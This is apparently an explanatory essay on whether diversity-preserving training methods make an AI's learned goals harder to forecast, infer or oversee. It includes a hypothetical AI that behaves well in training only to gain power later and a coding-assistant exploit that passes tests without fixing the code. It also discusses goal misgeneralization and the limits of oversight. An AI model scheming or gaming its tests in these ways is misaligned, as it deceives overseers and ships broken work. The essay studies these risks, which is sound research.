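# Does training that preserves diversity make an AI's goals harder to predict or oversee?

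## What does it mean to preserve diversity, and what would make a goal hard to predict or oversee?

A diversity-preserving training method deliberately keeps a machine-learning system's behaviour varied while it learns. Most training instead pushes towards whatever scores best, and the system often ends up with only one or a few ways of doing its task. Researchers preserve diversity mainly because a varied search can find solutions that a greedy one would miss, and because alternatives are useful when the preferred solution fails.

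Several different methods are described as preserving diversity. Novelty search rewards candidate solutions for behaving differently from earlier ones, rather than for making progress on the task. Quality-diversity methods collect many different solutions, each of which performs well compared with others of its type. An entropy bonus is an extra reward for keeping a single system's choices spread out during training. People often include weak KL penalties too. A KL penalty reduces the reward as a system's output probabilities move away from those of a reference model, usually the same model before this stage of training. A weak penalty lets the system change a lot but doesn't push it towards variety, so its outputs may still become narrow.

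### Policies, rewards and why training narrows behaviour

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a robot, a game player or a language model, by trial and reward. The agent observes its situation and takes an action, and a reward function gives the result a numerical score. The rule that picks the action is the policy, usually a neural network that gives each possible action a probability. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets out the standard formulation, in which training looks for the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. A language model's actions are words or pieces of words, so its policy gives probabilities for what comes next in the text.

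Other methods work on a whole population of policies. *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) describes one round of such a search as selecting some parents, varying them, evaluating the offspring by letting them act, and inserting the successful ones into the collection. If success means having the highest score overall, the descendants of a few early winners soon crowd out everything else. Quality-diversity methods change the insertion step so that a new policy competes only with policies that behave similarly.

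Inside a single policy the narrowing is less obvious, since one might expect two equally good answers to survive side by side. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, explain why they often don't. They strip the problem down to a policy that picks outcome i with probability pᵢ and collects a reward. The outcome's advantage, aᵢ, is the amount by which its reward exceeds the policy's current average. If training follows the slope of expected reward, the odds between two outcomes change at the rate

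d/dt log(pᵢ / pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ.

Training pushes each outcome's probability up or down according to its advantage multiplied by its current probability, because a policy learns most from what it tries most. Suppose a question has two right answers worth 1 each and a wrong answer worth 0, and the policy starts with probabilities of 40% and 30% for the right answers and 30% for the wrong one. The average reward is 0.7, so both right answers have an advantage of 0.3. But the more common one gets a push of 0.12 and the rarer one a push of 0.09. The more common answer extends its lead although it is no better, and it then gets an even larger share of the next push.

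Sinha and colleagues overstate their result when they call the collapse inevitable and its growth exponential. Under their own equation, if every outcome receives the same reward, every advantage is zero and there is no drift. In the example above, the drift slows as the wrong answer disappears. An entropy bonus or a KL penalty also opposes the drift, and Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that a carefully tuned KL penalty can hold back the narrowing.

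The result is usually called diversity collapse. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) defines it as convergence on a limited set of solutions to a problem, with the loss of other valid ones. *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026) reports it in models that learned board games by imitating examples, so reinforcement learning is not the only cause. Reinforcement learning also does not always have this effect. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), the same kind of reinforcement learning increased diversity on most tasks in one line of models and reduced it in another, probably because earlier training had already reduced the first line's diversity as far as it could.

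### Where diversity can live

A robot that carries medicine from a hospital's pharmacy to the wards may vary its individual actions, for example by drifting a little left or right in the corridor or pausing at a corner. Entropy bonuses usually act at this level, on the spread of the next action or the next word.

It may also vary whole strategies, taking the lift on one trip, using the ramp on another, and combining two orders on a third. Small variations in its path along the corridor don't guarantee this kind of variety. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, make the same distinction for mathematical solutions. Surface-level diversity is variety in wording, notation and layout. Approach-level diversity is variety in how the problem gets solved, such as by algebra or geometry, or by direct substitution or an auxiliary function. Rewriting y = mx + b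 as mx − y + b = 0 changes only the surface. They found that some training methods meant to protect diversity maintained the surface measures they targeted while the range of approaches shrank, so the claim that a method "preserves diversity" means little unless it specifies which kind.

Diversity can also be preserved across a population of policies. Engineers might keep two hundred delivery policies, each of which behaves rigidly but differently from the rest. The engineers choose which differences to measure, perhaps average speed and distance from the wall, and two policies that match on both count as the same even if they differ in other ways.

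The last place diversity can appear is across training runs, where it is easy to overlook because nobody puts it there on purpose. A number called the seed determines a run's random starting weights and the random order of its training data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) showed that changing only the seed can produce models that do equally well on ordinary tests but quite differently on stress tests. A developer who trains only once doesn't see this variety. Each run may even collapse onto a single strategy that differs from one run to the next.

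### What a learned goal is

Suppose the robot trains in a mock-up of the hospital and earns a reward whenever it delivers medicine to the ward that ordered it. In the mock-up, that ward always has a lamp lit over its door, so a robot whose goal is to reach the lit door earns the same reward on every trip as one whose goal is to reach the ward that ordered the medicine. Then the robot moves to the real hospital, where a cleaner has left a lamp on over an empty ward. A robot following the order would pass that ward, but one following lamps would navigate there skilfully and leave the medicine in an empty room.

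A learned goal is what a trained system in effect pursues, judged by what it does competently in situations where the possible goals would lead to different behaviour. The reward, by contrast, is a number that the training procedure uses to adjust the network. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) made a related distinction between the objective of the training procedure and an objective that the trained network might itself pursue, but it was concerned with networks that themselves search through possible plans. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses a less demanding definition, under which a system's behaviour is consistent with a goal if an observer can view it as performing that task well. The system need not contain any representation of the goal or any "desire" for it.

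The lamp case is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which a system can still do what its designers intended but competently does something else that matched their intention only in training. If the robot had instead spun helplessly on a wet floor, that would be a failure of capability. The distinction matters because, as Shah and colleagues point out, a system that skillfully pursues the wrong goal can do more harm than one that acts incompetently.

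The rewards in training were identical for following the order and following the lamp, so something else must determine which one the robot learns to follow. Shah and colleagues name two factors: the system's inductive biases, meaning its built-in leanings towards some solutions over others, and chance, including the random starting weights. Changing only the random seed might therefore change whether the robot follows orders or lamps.

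We can call the robot goal-directed without assuming that it wants anything, because the term describes its behaviour and can fit more or less well. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of explaining behaviour the intentional stance. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) summarizes it roughly as the view that there is no observer-independent truth about whether something is a goal-directed agent, only how well it fits that description. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott et al., 2024) scores a system by how well its choices can be predicted by assuming that it is optimizing for a given end. A mouse that always heads for the cheese scores high, while wandering entirely at random gives a score of zero. An entropy bonus that makes a system wander more at random therefore lowers its score, even if the system still favours the same end.

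Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that such a number can be objective. In a maze with no cheese, wandering and cheese-seeking look alike. They also ask how anyone could tell a goal from a slightly more detailed version of it, such as winning a tennis match from winning it by a certain margin. The same problem arises in the hospital example, where "the ward that ordered it" and "the ward that ordered it, on the day shift" lead to different behaviour only at night. In practice, an observer can name two candidate goals, find a situation where they call for different behaviour, and claim no more than that comparison supports.

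### Forecasting, inferring and noticing

"Hard to predict or oversee" covers three difficulties. One is forecasting the goal before training, when a developer knows only the reward, the tasks and the method. The essay *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* splits this into two questions: which motivations would produce behaviour that training strengthens, and which motivations the system leans towards anyway. Selection alone can fail to distinguish between very different motivations. An AI that seeks reward for its own sake, an AI that behaves well in training only to gain power later for some long-term end, and an AI with a patchwork of habits that each happened to be rewarded could all do equally well. Much then depends on the system's leanings, and perhaps on accidents during training. In the essay's example, an AI that gets caught and penalized for a trick early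 on may never try it again, even though a subtler version would have been rewarded. Diversity-preserving methods clearly matter here because they change what a system tries.

Inferring the goal after training is a different task because the engineer can now examine the system. They can light a lamp over the wrong door and watch what the system does, or look inside the network for signs of what it tracks. Both methods require candidate goals, since someone who has never thought about lamps will not run the lamp test. The training record is a poor substitute for examining the system because, as the follow-up essay *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* stresses, identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different results in use, depending on the motivation behind it.

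People can notice an AI misbehaving in use without any theory of its goal, as a nurse does on finding medicine in an empty room. But someone has to be watching, with an idea of what normal behaviour looks like and time to step in. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, list the usual means of oversight, including people who review outputs and can intervene, reasoning that an overseer can read, and automatic monitors that are cheap to run and escalate doubtful cases. They add that scale and complexity limit human review.

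A method may ease one of these difficulties and worsen another. Training two hundred delivery policies instead of one makes the goal of any particular policy harder to forecast. It may also make inference easier, because engineers who see the policies behave differently at the lit door discover a question they had not thought to ask. If the hospital then uses all two hundred policies, the nurses see two hundred different patterns of normal behavior, so an odd delivery stands out less. An entropy bonus could make the robot's route unpredictable while its destination stays certain.

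### The worry and the hope

A fixed reward, however crude, gives an overseer a reason to expect high-scoring behaviour more than low-scoring behaviour. Sheth and colleagues argue that open-ended systems, which go on producing new things without a fixed objective, lack this basis for prediction, and that explicit pressure for novelty drives behaviour further from anything seen before. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, attribute the problem to indirect incentives. In ordinary training the incentive nearly always directly expresses what the designer wants, whereas in open-ended search it is often a guess about which conditions will produce something good, and the agents that emerge may pursue ends of their own. Evolution, for example, selected for survival and reproduction but produced humans, who use birth control. Even *Open-Endedness is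 Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024), which favours open-ended systems, lists goal misgeneralization among the risks. The strongest version of the worry is that a search that reaches more kinds of behaviour will also reach more goals that nobody anticipated, and that one of them will pass every test the designers thought of. This argument applies most strongly to novelty search, and less to an entropy bonus, which leaves the task reward in place.

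In the lamp example, ordinary training also settles on one of the goals that fit, but it produces a single robot without showing the alternatives. A varied search could show them side by side. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) describes how to train several functions that agree on the training data and disagree on new cases, then use a few well-chosen labels to pick among them. *Diversified Residual Symbolic Regression* (2026) makes a similar point about quality-diversity methods, which let people choose afterwards without writing every preference into the objective beforehand. Variety may also help when conditions change, since a system that has lost its valid alternatives has less to fall back on. And a varied search can find failures before the public does. Sheth and colleagues accept this as an important argument for diversity, but reply that the same methods can produce less predictable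 failures once a system is operating outside the conditions anyone evaluated.

The worry that a diverse search will reach unexpected goals and the hope that comparing systems will reveal problems with their goals both assume that systems that behave differently also tend to pursue different things. If two hundred robots each take a different route to the lit door, the search has reached no unexpected goal, and comparing the robots will not reveal the problem with the lamp.

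## How do novelty search and quality-diversity methods work?

Novelty search and quality-diversity methods evolve a population of policies through random changes and trial runs. Both use a handful of measurements, usually chosen in advance, to define how policies differ. The choice of measurements limits what we can learn about goals from the resulting variety. The experiments below mainly recorded where robots went and how well they performed, so they are evidence about behaviour and capability, not about learned goals.

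### Novelty search

Lehman and Stanley (2008) introduced novelty search in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*. An ordinary evolutionary algorithm uses a fitness function to score each candidate by its progress towards the objective. Novelty search instead scores each candidate by how much its behaviour differs from that of earlier candidates, and leaves the rest of the algorithm unchanged.

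The user first chooses a behaviour descriptor, a short list of numbers that summarizes what a candidate did in its trial. For a robot it might be the coordinates of the place where it stopped. The program then compares each new candidate's descriptor with those of the current population and those in an archive, a lasting record of candidates that were unusual when they first appeared. A candidate's novelty, ρ(x), is its mean distance to its k nearest neighbours in that combined set:

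ρ(x) = (1/k) · [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

Here μ₁ is the nearest neighbour, μ₂ the next nearest, and so on. The most novel candidates become parents, and any candidate whose novelty exceeds a threshold also joins the archive. Without an archive, the population could drift back and forth between regions and be rewarded each time for rediscovering the same behaviour.

Suppose that delivery robots leave a pharmacy at one end of a long corridor, and the descriptor is the distance at which each robot stops. Earlier robots stopped at 10, 11, 12, 13 and 30 metres, and k is 3. A new robot that stops at 12 metres has its nearest neighbours at distances of 0, 1 and 1, so its novelty is about 0.67. Another stops at 22 metres, and its nearest neighbours are 8, 9 and 10 metres away, so its novelty is 9. The search selects the robot at 22 metres to reproduce and, if the threshold is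 3, also adds it to the archive. Once two of its descendants have stopped at 21 and 23 metres, the next robot to stop at 22 scores only 0.67, and the search selects robots that stop in less crowded parts of the corridor instead.

Suppose the ward that ordered the medicine is behind the wall at 13 metres, and the only way in is through a passage at the far end of the corridor. If the score were straight-line distance to the ward, the robot at 12 metres would score better than the one at 22, and its descendants would gather at the wall. Researchers call such an objective deceptive, because following it step by step leads away from the solution. Novelty search avoids this problem because its score doesn't depend on where the ward is. Someone still has to check each robot against the real task to know when to stop the search.

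### The maze experiments

Lehman and Stanley tested the idea on simulated robots in two mazes. Each robot had six sensors that measured the distance to nearby walls and four that showed the direction of the goal. It had 400 time steps to move and succeeded if it finished within five units of the goal. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) reports the same runs along with a series of variations.

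The researchers evolved the robots' neural networks with NEAT, an existing algorithm that starts with small networks and gradually adds nodes and connections. They ran it with three scoring methods. Objective-driven search scored a robot by how close it finished to the goal, novelty search scored it by how far its finishing point was from those of other robots, and a control assigned scores at random.

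In the easier maze, both novelty search and objective-driven search succeeded in all 40 runs, but novelty search needed about 18,000 trials on average and objective-driven search about 56,000. The harder maze has a dead end close to the goal, and a robot can reach the goal only by first entering areas that score much worse.

| Method in the hard maze | Runs that solved it |
|---|---|
| Novelty search, described by finishing point | 39 of 40 |
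| Objective-driven search | 3 of 40 |
| Random selection | 4 of 40 |
| Novelty search, archive limited to 250 entries | 40 of 40 |
| Novelty search, described only by distance to the goal | 11 of 40 |
| Novelty search, two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 |
| Objective-driven search, two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 |

The original case that diversity improves capability rests on these results. The algorithm nearly always reached the goal when its score ignored the goal, but did no better than selecting robots at random when its score rewarded progress toward it. Lehman and Stanley argue that this happens because the objective fails to reward the stepping stones, the intermediate behaviours that a solution builds on. In *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, they go further and argue that more ambitious objectives give less useful guidance.

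Novelty search is faster than trying every network because it looks for new behaviours, and there are far fewer behaviours than networks. Thousands of different networks drive a robot into the same corner, and all count as one behaviour. NEAT also tends to produce simple behaviours before complicated ones. Lehman and Stanley use the example of a two-legged robot that at first only falls over. The search rewards it for falling in new ways, but these soon run out, and after that the robot can only do something new by staying upright. When they tested this in simulation, novelty search produced robots that walked significantly further than those from objective-driven search.

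The last two rows of the table show how much the result depends on the setting. With two outer walls removed, a robot could earn novelty indefinitely by wandering into the empty space outside in slightly different directions, without learning anything about the maze. Objective-driven search did no better there, but novelty search does need an environment or descriptor that limits the available behaviours. It also does not select for improvements to a solution once it has found one, so Lehman and Stanley suggest refining the best candidates with an ordinary objective-driven search.

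Success in the maze also doesn't show what goal the robot has learned. The robot could be using its direction sensors to head for the maze's endpoint, or it could have learned a series of turns that happens to end there. Researchers could find out which by moving the endpoint, but not from the success rate alone.

### Adding quality

Finishing points work well as a descriptor in a maze because one of them is the solution. Other kinds of variety have little to do with performance. In *Evolving a Diversity of Creatures through Novelty Search and Local Competition*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) evolved simulated creatures and described them by height, mass and number of active joints. Novelty search alone produced a wide range of bodies that couldn't move effectively.

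Rewarding speed as well as novelty would make every creature compete with the fastest body type, and tall thin creatures would lose to medium-sized ones however well they moved for their shape. Lehman and Stanley instead made the competition local by scoring each creature on how many of its 15 nearest neighbours in body shape it outperforms. A tall hopper that travels further than 12 of its 15 neighbours scores 12, even if a four-legged creature elsewhere in the population travels ten times as far. Selection then favours creatures with a good trade-off between this local score and novelty, and also rewards genetic variety.

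Over 15 runs of each version, global competition combined with novelty produced the best single creature. Local competition produced better creatures across the whole range of body types, and a typical run ended with hoppers, a crab-like creature and several kinds of quadruped in one population. Unlike in the maze, greater variety here came with lower peak performance.

*Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) presented a simpler method, MAP-Elites, which fixes the niches in advance. The user divides the descriptor space into a grid, and each cell holds the best candidate of its type found so far. For the hospital robots, 20 bands of average speed and 10 bands of distance from the wall would give 200 cells.

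The program starts by placing some random policies in the cells that match their behavior. It then picks an occupied cell at random, copies the policy there with a mutation, and runs the copy to measure its speed, its distance from the wall and its number of deliveries. Suppose the copy is fast, stays close to the wall and makes 64 deliveries. If the cell for that behavior already holds a policy that makes 70, the program discards the copy. If the copy had been slow and landed in an empty cell, the program would have kept it even with only 12 deliveries. The program repeats this many thousands of times, so more cells fill up and the policies in them improve.

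A child often lands in a different cell from its parent, so progress in one cell can help another. Mouret and Clune traced the ancestry of some of the final policies and found that most had parents nearby on the map, but that their lineages extended far across it. These lineages illustrate the stepping-stone argument.

Mouret and Clune's evidence on whether MAP-Elites finds better solutions is mixed. In one test, small neural networks had to detect whether both halves of an eight-pixel image contained a target pattern. Over 20 runs, MAP-Elites filled more of the map than objective-driven evolution, novelty search with local competition or random sampling, and it also found a better single network. In a second test, with simulated soft-bodied robots, it again filled far more of the map, but its fastest robot was not significantly faster than those from the other methods. Many of its cells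 held designs well short of the best known for their type, probably because it had to spread its trials so widely. Mouret and Clune called the data preliminary, and some of the soft-robot runs had not finished.

One narrow strip of the soft-robot map contained unusually fast robots that were only one unit thick, and they owed their speed to a quirk of the simulator. Researchers would probably have missed this if the search had returned only a single winner.

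Mouret and Clune also argue that it is easier to predict where MAP-Elites will search than where novelty search will. MAP-Elites chooses parents evenly from the occupied cells, and only the contents of the cells change. In novelty search, a region that was sparse earlier may be crowded now and comparatively sparse again later, so it's hard to predict where the search will concentrate. This argument is about the search process rather than the goals of the policies it produces, but a developer trying to forecast those goals would have to start from the search process. The fixed grid makes the search more orderly, but MAP-Elites can never add a new kind of cell, so it can't discover a type of behaviour that the grid doesn't already include.

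### Surprise search

Whereas novelty search compares a candidate with behaviour already seen, *Surprise Search* (Gravina, Liapis and Yannakakis, 2016) compares it with a prediction. The program groups the robots' finishing points in each generation into clusters, measures how each cluster's centre moved between the last two generations, and extends that movement in a straight line by one more step to predict its next position. A robot's surprise score is the distance from its finishing point to the nearest predicted centre.

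Suppose a cluster of robots in the hospital corridor stopped at around 10 metres two generations ago and around 14 metres in the last generation. Surprise search then predicts 18 metres for the next one. A robot that stops at 18 metres scores zero, even if no robot has stopped there before. A robot that stops at 10 metres scores 8, even though earlier robots stopped there. Surprise search can therefore return to abandoned behaviours that novelty search would ignore.

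On Lehman and Stanley's hard maze, surprise search succeeded in 49 of 50 runs and novelty search in 48. Surprise search needed about 21,000 trials on average, against 27,000 for novelty search. That gap is weak evidence, since Gravina and colleagues tried many values for the number of clusters and kept the one that solved the maze most often. A control with random predictions did badly, which is better evidence that the predictions matter. In *Quality Diversity Through Surprise* (2018), the same researchers later tested combinations of the methods on 60 computer-generated mazes and report that adding surprise to novelty and local competition solved more mazes in fewer trials.

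### Diversity depends on the descriptor

All of these methods produce variety in whatever the descriptor measures, but they may leave everything else uniform. For example, *Quality Diversity* (Pugh, Soros and Stanley, 2016) uses two descriptors for the same maze robots. One is the robot's finishing point. The other records which of the four compass directions the robot mostly faced in each fifth of the trial, which gives 4⁵ = 1,024 possible behaviours.

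A robot that drives north into a dead end and one that drives north along an open passage count as the same if behaviour is measured by direction, but as different if it is measured by finishing point. The reverse is true of two robots that reach the goal by opposite routes. Pugh and colleagues point out that a search could collect every one of the direction behaviours without a single robot reaching the goal. The search would get a perfect score for diversity, even though all 1,024 robots had failed to do what the user wanted.

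A descriptor is called aligned with quality if finding new behaviours also tends to improve performance. Finishing points in a maze are strongly aligned, which helps to explain novelty search's success there. Most published work on quality-diversity uses unaligned descriptors, because the differences people want, such as the number of legs on a walking robot, don't in themselves improve performance. The maze result is therefore a poor guide to how much diversity will improve capability elsewhere. Even a descriptor built from the objective can fail. In the table above, novelty search solved the maze in only 11 of 40 runs when it described robots by their distance to the goal, because robots on opposite sides of the goal can then count as the same.

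One response is to measure more. Lehman and Stanley recorded each robot's position at 200 moments instead of one, giving a descriptor of 400 numbers, and novelty search still solved the hard maze about as quickly. Adding measurements to a MAP-Elites grid is harder, because six measurements with ten bands each already make a million cells. A longer descriptor also still contains only what somebody thought to record. The hospital's engineers could log every position of every robot in the mock-up and still not learn whether the robots were heading for the lamp or the right ward, because the two are always in the same place there.

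Other researchers let the program find its own measurements. Etcheverry, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-Diversity Search in Complex Systems, A Recipe for Artificial Open-Endedness?*, warn that discoveries can vary widely by one descriptor but little by others that people might care about. Their system learns a growing set of descriptors and looks for variety under each. Le Tolguenec, Rachelson and colleagues (2022), in *Curiosity creates Diversity in Policy Search*, use no descriptor. They train a network to predict what will happen after each action, and reward policies for reaching situations where its predictions are wrong. They report better results than MAP-Elites on maze and robot-control tasks. But in both cases a trained network now determines which differences count, in place of a list that an engineer can read.

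Policies that look different on the map may also be closely related. Vassiliades and Mouret (2018), in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, argue that the best policies of every type probably sit close together in the space of genomes, the numbers that encode each policy. They point out that widely spread behaviours require widely spread genomes only if behaviour changes in simple proportion to the genome. The ancestry study by Mouret and Clune is consistent with this, since the four final networks whose full ancestry they drew all descended from the same random starting network. If the hospital policies shared an ancestor that happened to follow lamps, the whole grid might inherit the habit. Nothing in the selection rule would remove it, because it doesn't reduce deliveries in training.

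### Language models in the loop

Random mutation works badly on computer programs because most random edits break the code. A language model can propose edits that make sense. In *AlphaEvolve* (2025), Novikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind show a model some earlier programs with their scores and ask it for an improvement. An automatic test scores the new program, and a database partly based on MAP-Elites selects the programs to show the model next.

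Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, applied a similar loop to coding agents that rewrite their own code. The agents' tools and instructions change, but the underlying language model stays fixed. The program keeps an archive of working agents and favours parents that have high scores and few offspring. On SWE-bench, a test made from real software problems, the best agent's score rose from 20% to 50%. A version without the archive, which always built on the latest agent, improved much less. This resembles the maze result, but the archive uses no behaviour descriptor, so it doesn't guarantee any particular kind of variety.

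Language models can also judge what is worth keeping. In *OMNI-EPIC* (2025), Faldor, Zhang and colleagues use one to invent new training tasks for simulated robots and write the code for them. A model then compares each task with the most similar earlier ones and rejects those that aren't interestingly different. This avoids having to write down a descriptor, which is nearly impossible for something as broad as "an interesting new task". But it also makes it harder to find out what the method leaves out. An engineer can see that a grid of speed and distance from the wall leaves out lamps, but she would have to test a language model to find its omissions.

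## How do entropy bonuses and KL penalties work, and what do they do for capability?

Entropy bonuses and KL penalties act on a single policy rather than a population. Each adds a term to the reward that depends on how the policy spreads its probability over possible outputs. In most recent work on them, researchers study language models that solve maths and coding problems, measuring how often the answers are right and how much they vary. These experiments provide evidence about behaviour and capability but don't test which goal a model has learned.

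### Entropy and KL divergence

Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. If a policy p gives output y the probability p(y), its entropy is

H(p) = −Σ p(y) log p(y),

where Σ means a sum over all possible outputs and log is the natural logarithm. A policy that always produces the same output has an entropy of 0. One that chooses evenly among n outputs has an entropy of log n, which is the maximum.

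Suppose a coding assistant can respond to a failing program in three ways. Output A is the usual repair, B is an unusual but genuine repair, and C is an exploit that makes the automatic tests pass without fixing the program. Before reinforcement learning, the model produces A 90% of the time, B 9% and C 1%. The entropy of this distribution is 0.36, compared with 1.10 for an even split.

KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far a policy p has moved from a reference model q:

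KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)]

The KL divergence is zero when the policy matches the reference and positive otherwise. The policy's own probability weights each term, so the divergence is large when the policy often does something the reference rarely does, but small when the policy merely stops doing something rare. With the coding assistant's starting model as the reference, the divergence is 4.6 for a policy that always produces C but only 0.11 for one that always produces A. An even split between all three, the most varied policy possible, has a divergence of 1.27, so its KL penalty is twelve times as large as the penalty for a complete collapse onto A.

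### The policies that each method favours

Under a KL penalty of strength b, training tries to maximize the expected reward minus b·KL(p‖q). Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, sets out the standard proof that the best possible policy is

p*(y) = q(y) · exp(r(y)/b) / Z,

where r(y) is the reward for output y and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof takes the logarithm of this formula and rearranges it to give r(y) = b log [p*(y)/q(y)] + b log Z. When this expression replaces the reward in the objective, the terms containing q cancel, which leaves

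b log Z − b·KL(p‖p*).

The first part is the same for every policy. The second part is a penalty that is zero only when p equals p*, so p* is the unique best policy.

With an entropy bonus of strength a, training tries to maximize the expected reward plus a·H(p). Let u be a uniform reference that gives each of n outputs the probability 1/n. Its definition implies that KL(p‖u) = log n − H(p), so adding a·H(p) to the reward has the same effect as subtracting a·KL(p‖u), apart from a constant. An entropy bonus is therefore a KL penalty towards a reference that considers every output equally likely. The best policy follows from the same formula, with q dropping out because it is the same for every output:

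p*(y) = exp(r(y)/a) / Z

Now suppose A and B each earn a reward of 1 and the exploit, C, earns 2, perhaps because it passes some tests that honest repairs fail. With a KL penalty of strength 0.2, the base probabilities of A and B are multiplied by exp(5), about 148, and that of C by exp(10), about 22,000. This gives weights of 134 for A, 13 for B and 220 for C, so C gets 60% of the probability.

| Objective | A (ordinary) | B (unusual, honest) | C (exploit) |
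|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| KL penalty, b = 1 | 88.5% | 8.8% | 2.7% |
| KL penalty, b = 0.2 | 36.4% | 3.6% | 60.0% |
| KL penalty, b = 0.05 | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 100% |
| Entropy bonus, a = 1 | 21.2% | 21.2% | 57.6% |
| Entropy bonus, a = 0.2 | 0.7% | 0.7% | 98.7% |

The rows for the KL penalty show why a weak penalty doesn't preserve diversity. As b falls from 1 to 0.2, the entropy rises from 0.42 to 0.80, because probability shifts to the exploit from an output that used to dominate. At b = 0.05 the exploit has nearly all the probability, and the entropy is close to zero. The ordinary repair, A, remains ten times as likely as the unusual one, B, throughout, because they earn the same reward and the penalty keeps their original ratio.

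The outcome depends on the reward gap divided by b. In this example, the exploit gets more than 99% of the probability once that ratio passes about 9.2. *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) proves a more general version for groups of similar solutions. For any fixed penalty strength, a large enough lead in reward makes the best policy concentrate almost entirely on one group.

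Replacing a KL penalty with an entropy bonus removes the protection that a good reference model gives against rare bad outputs. At strength 1, this raises the unusual honest repair from 8.8% to 21.2%, but it also raises the exploit from 2.7% to 57.6%. The starting model made the exploit ninety times less likely than the ordinary repair, and the entropy bonus does not take this into account. The protection depends on the reference model, and one that already cheated half the time would provide very little.

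Developers can also use both terms together, in which case the best policy is proportional to q(y)^(b/(a+b)) · exp(r(y)/(a+b)). Adding an entropy bonus to a KL penalty can make the exploit more or less likely. With a penalty of 1, adding a bonus of 1 raises the exploit's probability from 2.7% to 12%. With a penalty of 0.1, the exploit already dominates, so adding a bonus of 0.1 lowers its probability from 99.6% to 92% by spreading some of it to other outputs.

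A uniform reference is a strange choice for a language model, since nearly all possible strings of text are gibberish. How much harm it does depends sharply on the size of the entropy bonus. Suppose a model is choosing its next token (a word or piece of a word) from 100,000 options, and only one earns a reward of 1 while the others earn nothing. With an entropy bonus of 0.1, the best policy chooses the right token only 18% of the time. With a bonus of 0.05, it chooses the right token more than 99.9% of the time.

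### Why training may not reach these policies

The formulas describe the best possible policy. A real network may be unable to represent it, and training may stop early or get stuck. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) note in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* that developers rarely train models to convergence. Training starts from the reference model, so the policy usually stays fairly close to it even without a KL penalty.

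The difference between the best policy and the actual one matters most when the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With that reward, as b shrinks towards zero, the formula gives the starting model with its wrong answers removed. The right answers keep their original proportions, so in theory even a very weak KL penalty preserves all the starting model's variety among right answers. If b is exactly zero, every mixture of right answers scores the same, so the objective doesn't favour a varied one.

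Dymetman tested this on a very small model that generates sequences of three tokens, each of them 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match, as they do in 9 of the 27 possible sequences. The trained policy takes only the previous token as input, so it generates the last token without direct access to the first.

At b = 0.5 the policy still spread its probability over about 19 sequences. At b = 0.2 it put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, which it can get right by copying the previous token. At b = 0.1 it put 97% on 000 alone. The six right answers it had mostly stopped producing would together have had about 49% of the probability under the ideal policy.

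Dymetman attributes the collapse mainly to the policy's inability to represent the ideal mixture. That explains the loss of the six sequences that need a longer memory, but not the loss of 111 and 222. A policy that kept all three copying sequences in their original proportions would be equally accurate and closer to the starting model, so it would score better on the penalized objective, and training must have failed to find it. Sinha and colleagues describe a drift towards the most common right answer, which is a likely reason.

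Nicolicioiu and colleagues got a better result in another toy problem, where a policy chose among 100 actions and two separate blocks of actions earned the reward. They used GRPO, a widely used training algorithm that samples several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The policy kept both blocks at every positive KL strength they tried. However, it assigned probabilities to single actions and didn't have to build answers token by token. Together, the two experiments show that a weak KL penalty can preserve variety in simple conditions, but the formula alone is not enough reason to expect the same in a large language model.

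An entropy bonus doesn't guarantee diversity either. Sinha and colleagues trained policies, all with an entropy bonus, on a grid with several equally good destinations. The policy trained with GRPO still put most of its probability on one destination.

### Entropy and accuracy in language models

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards a language model when an automatic check accepts its answer. Researchers usually report its results as pass@k, the chance that at least one of k tries at a problem succeeds. If a single try succeeds with probability P, then pass@k is 1 − (1 − P)ᵏ. One model might solve each of two problems half the time, while another always solves the first and never the second. Averaged over the two problems, both have a pass@1 of 50%, but with eight tries the first model reaches 99.6% and the second remains at 50%. Training that narrows a model's range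 of answers can therefore leave its accuracy on a single try intact while reducing the benefit of trying again.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues studied eleven models from four families in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025). They used three training algorithms and no KL penalty. After the first 200 updates, about a twelfth of the training, the models had lost 73% of their entropy and made 76% of their eventual gain in performance. Cui and colleagues fitted the relationship with the formula

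R = −c·e^H + d,

where R is performance, H is entropy, and c and d are fitted constants. At zero entropy, e^H equals 1, so performance cannot exceed d − c. On this account a model pays for accuracy with entropy and stops improving once it has none left.

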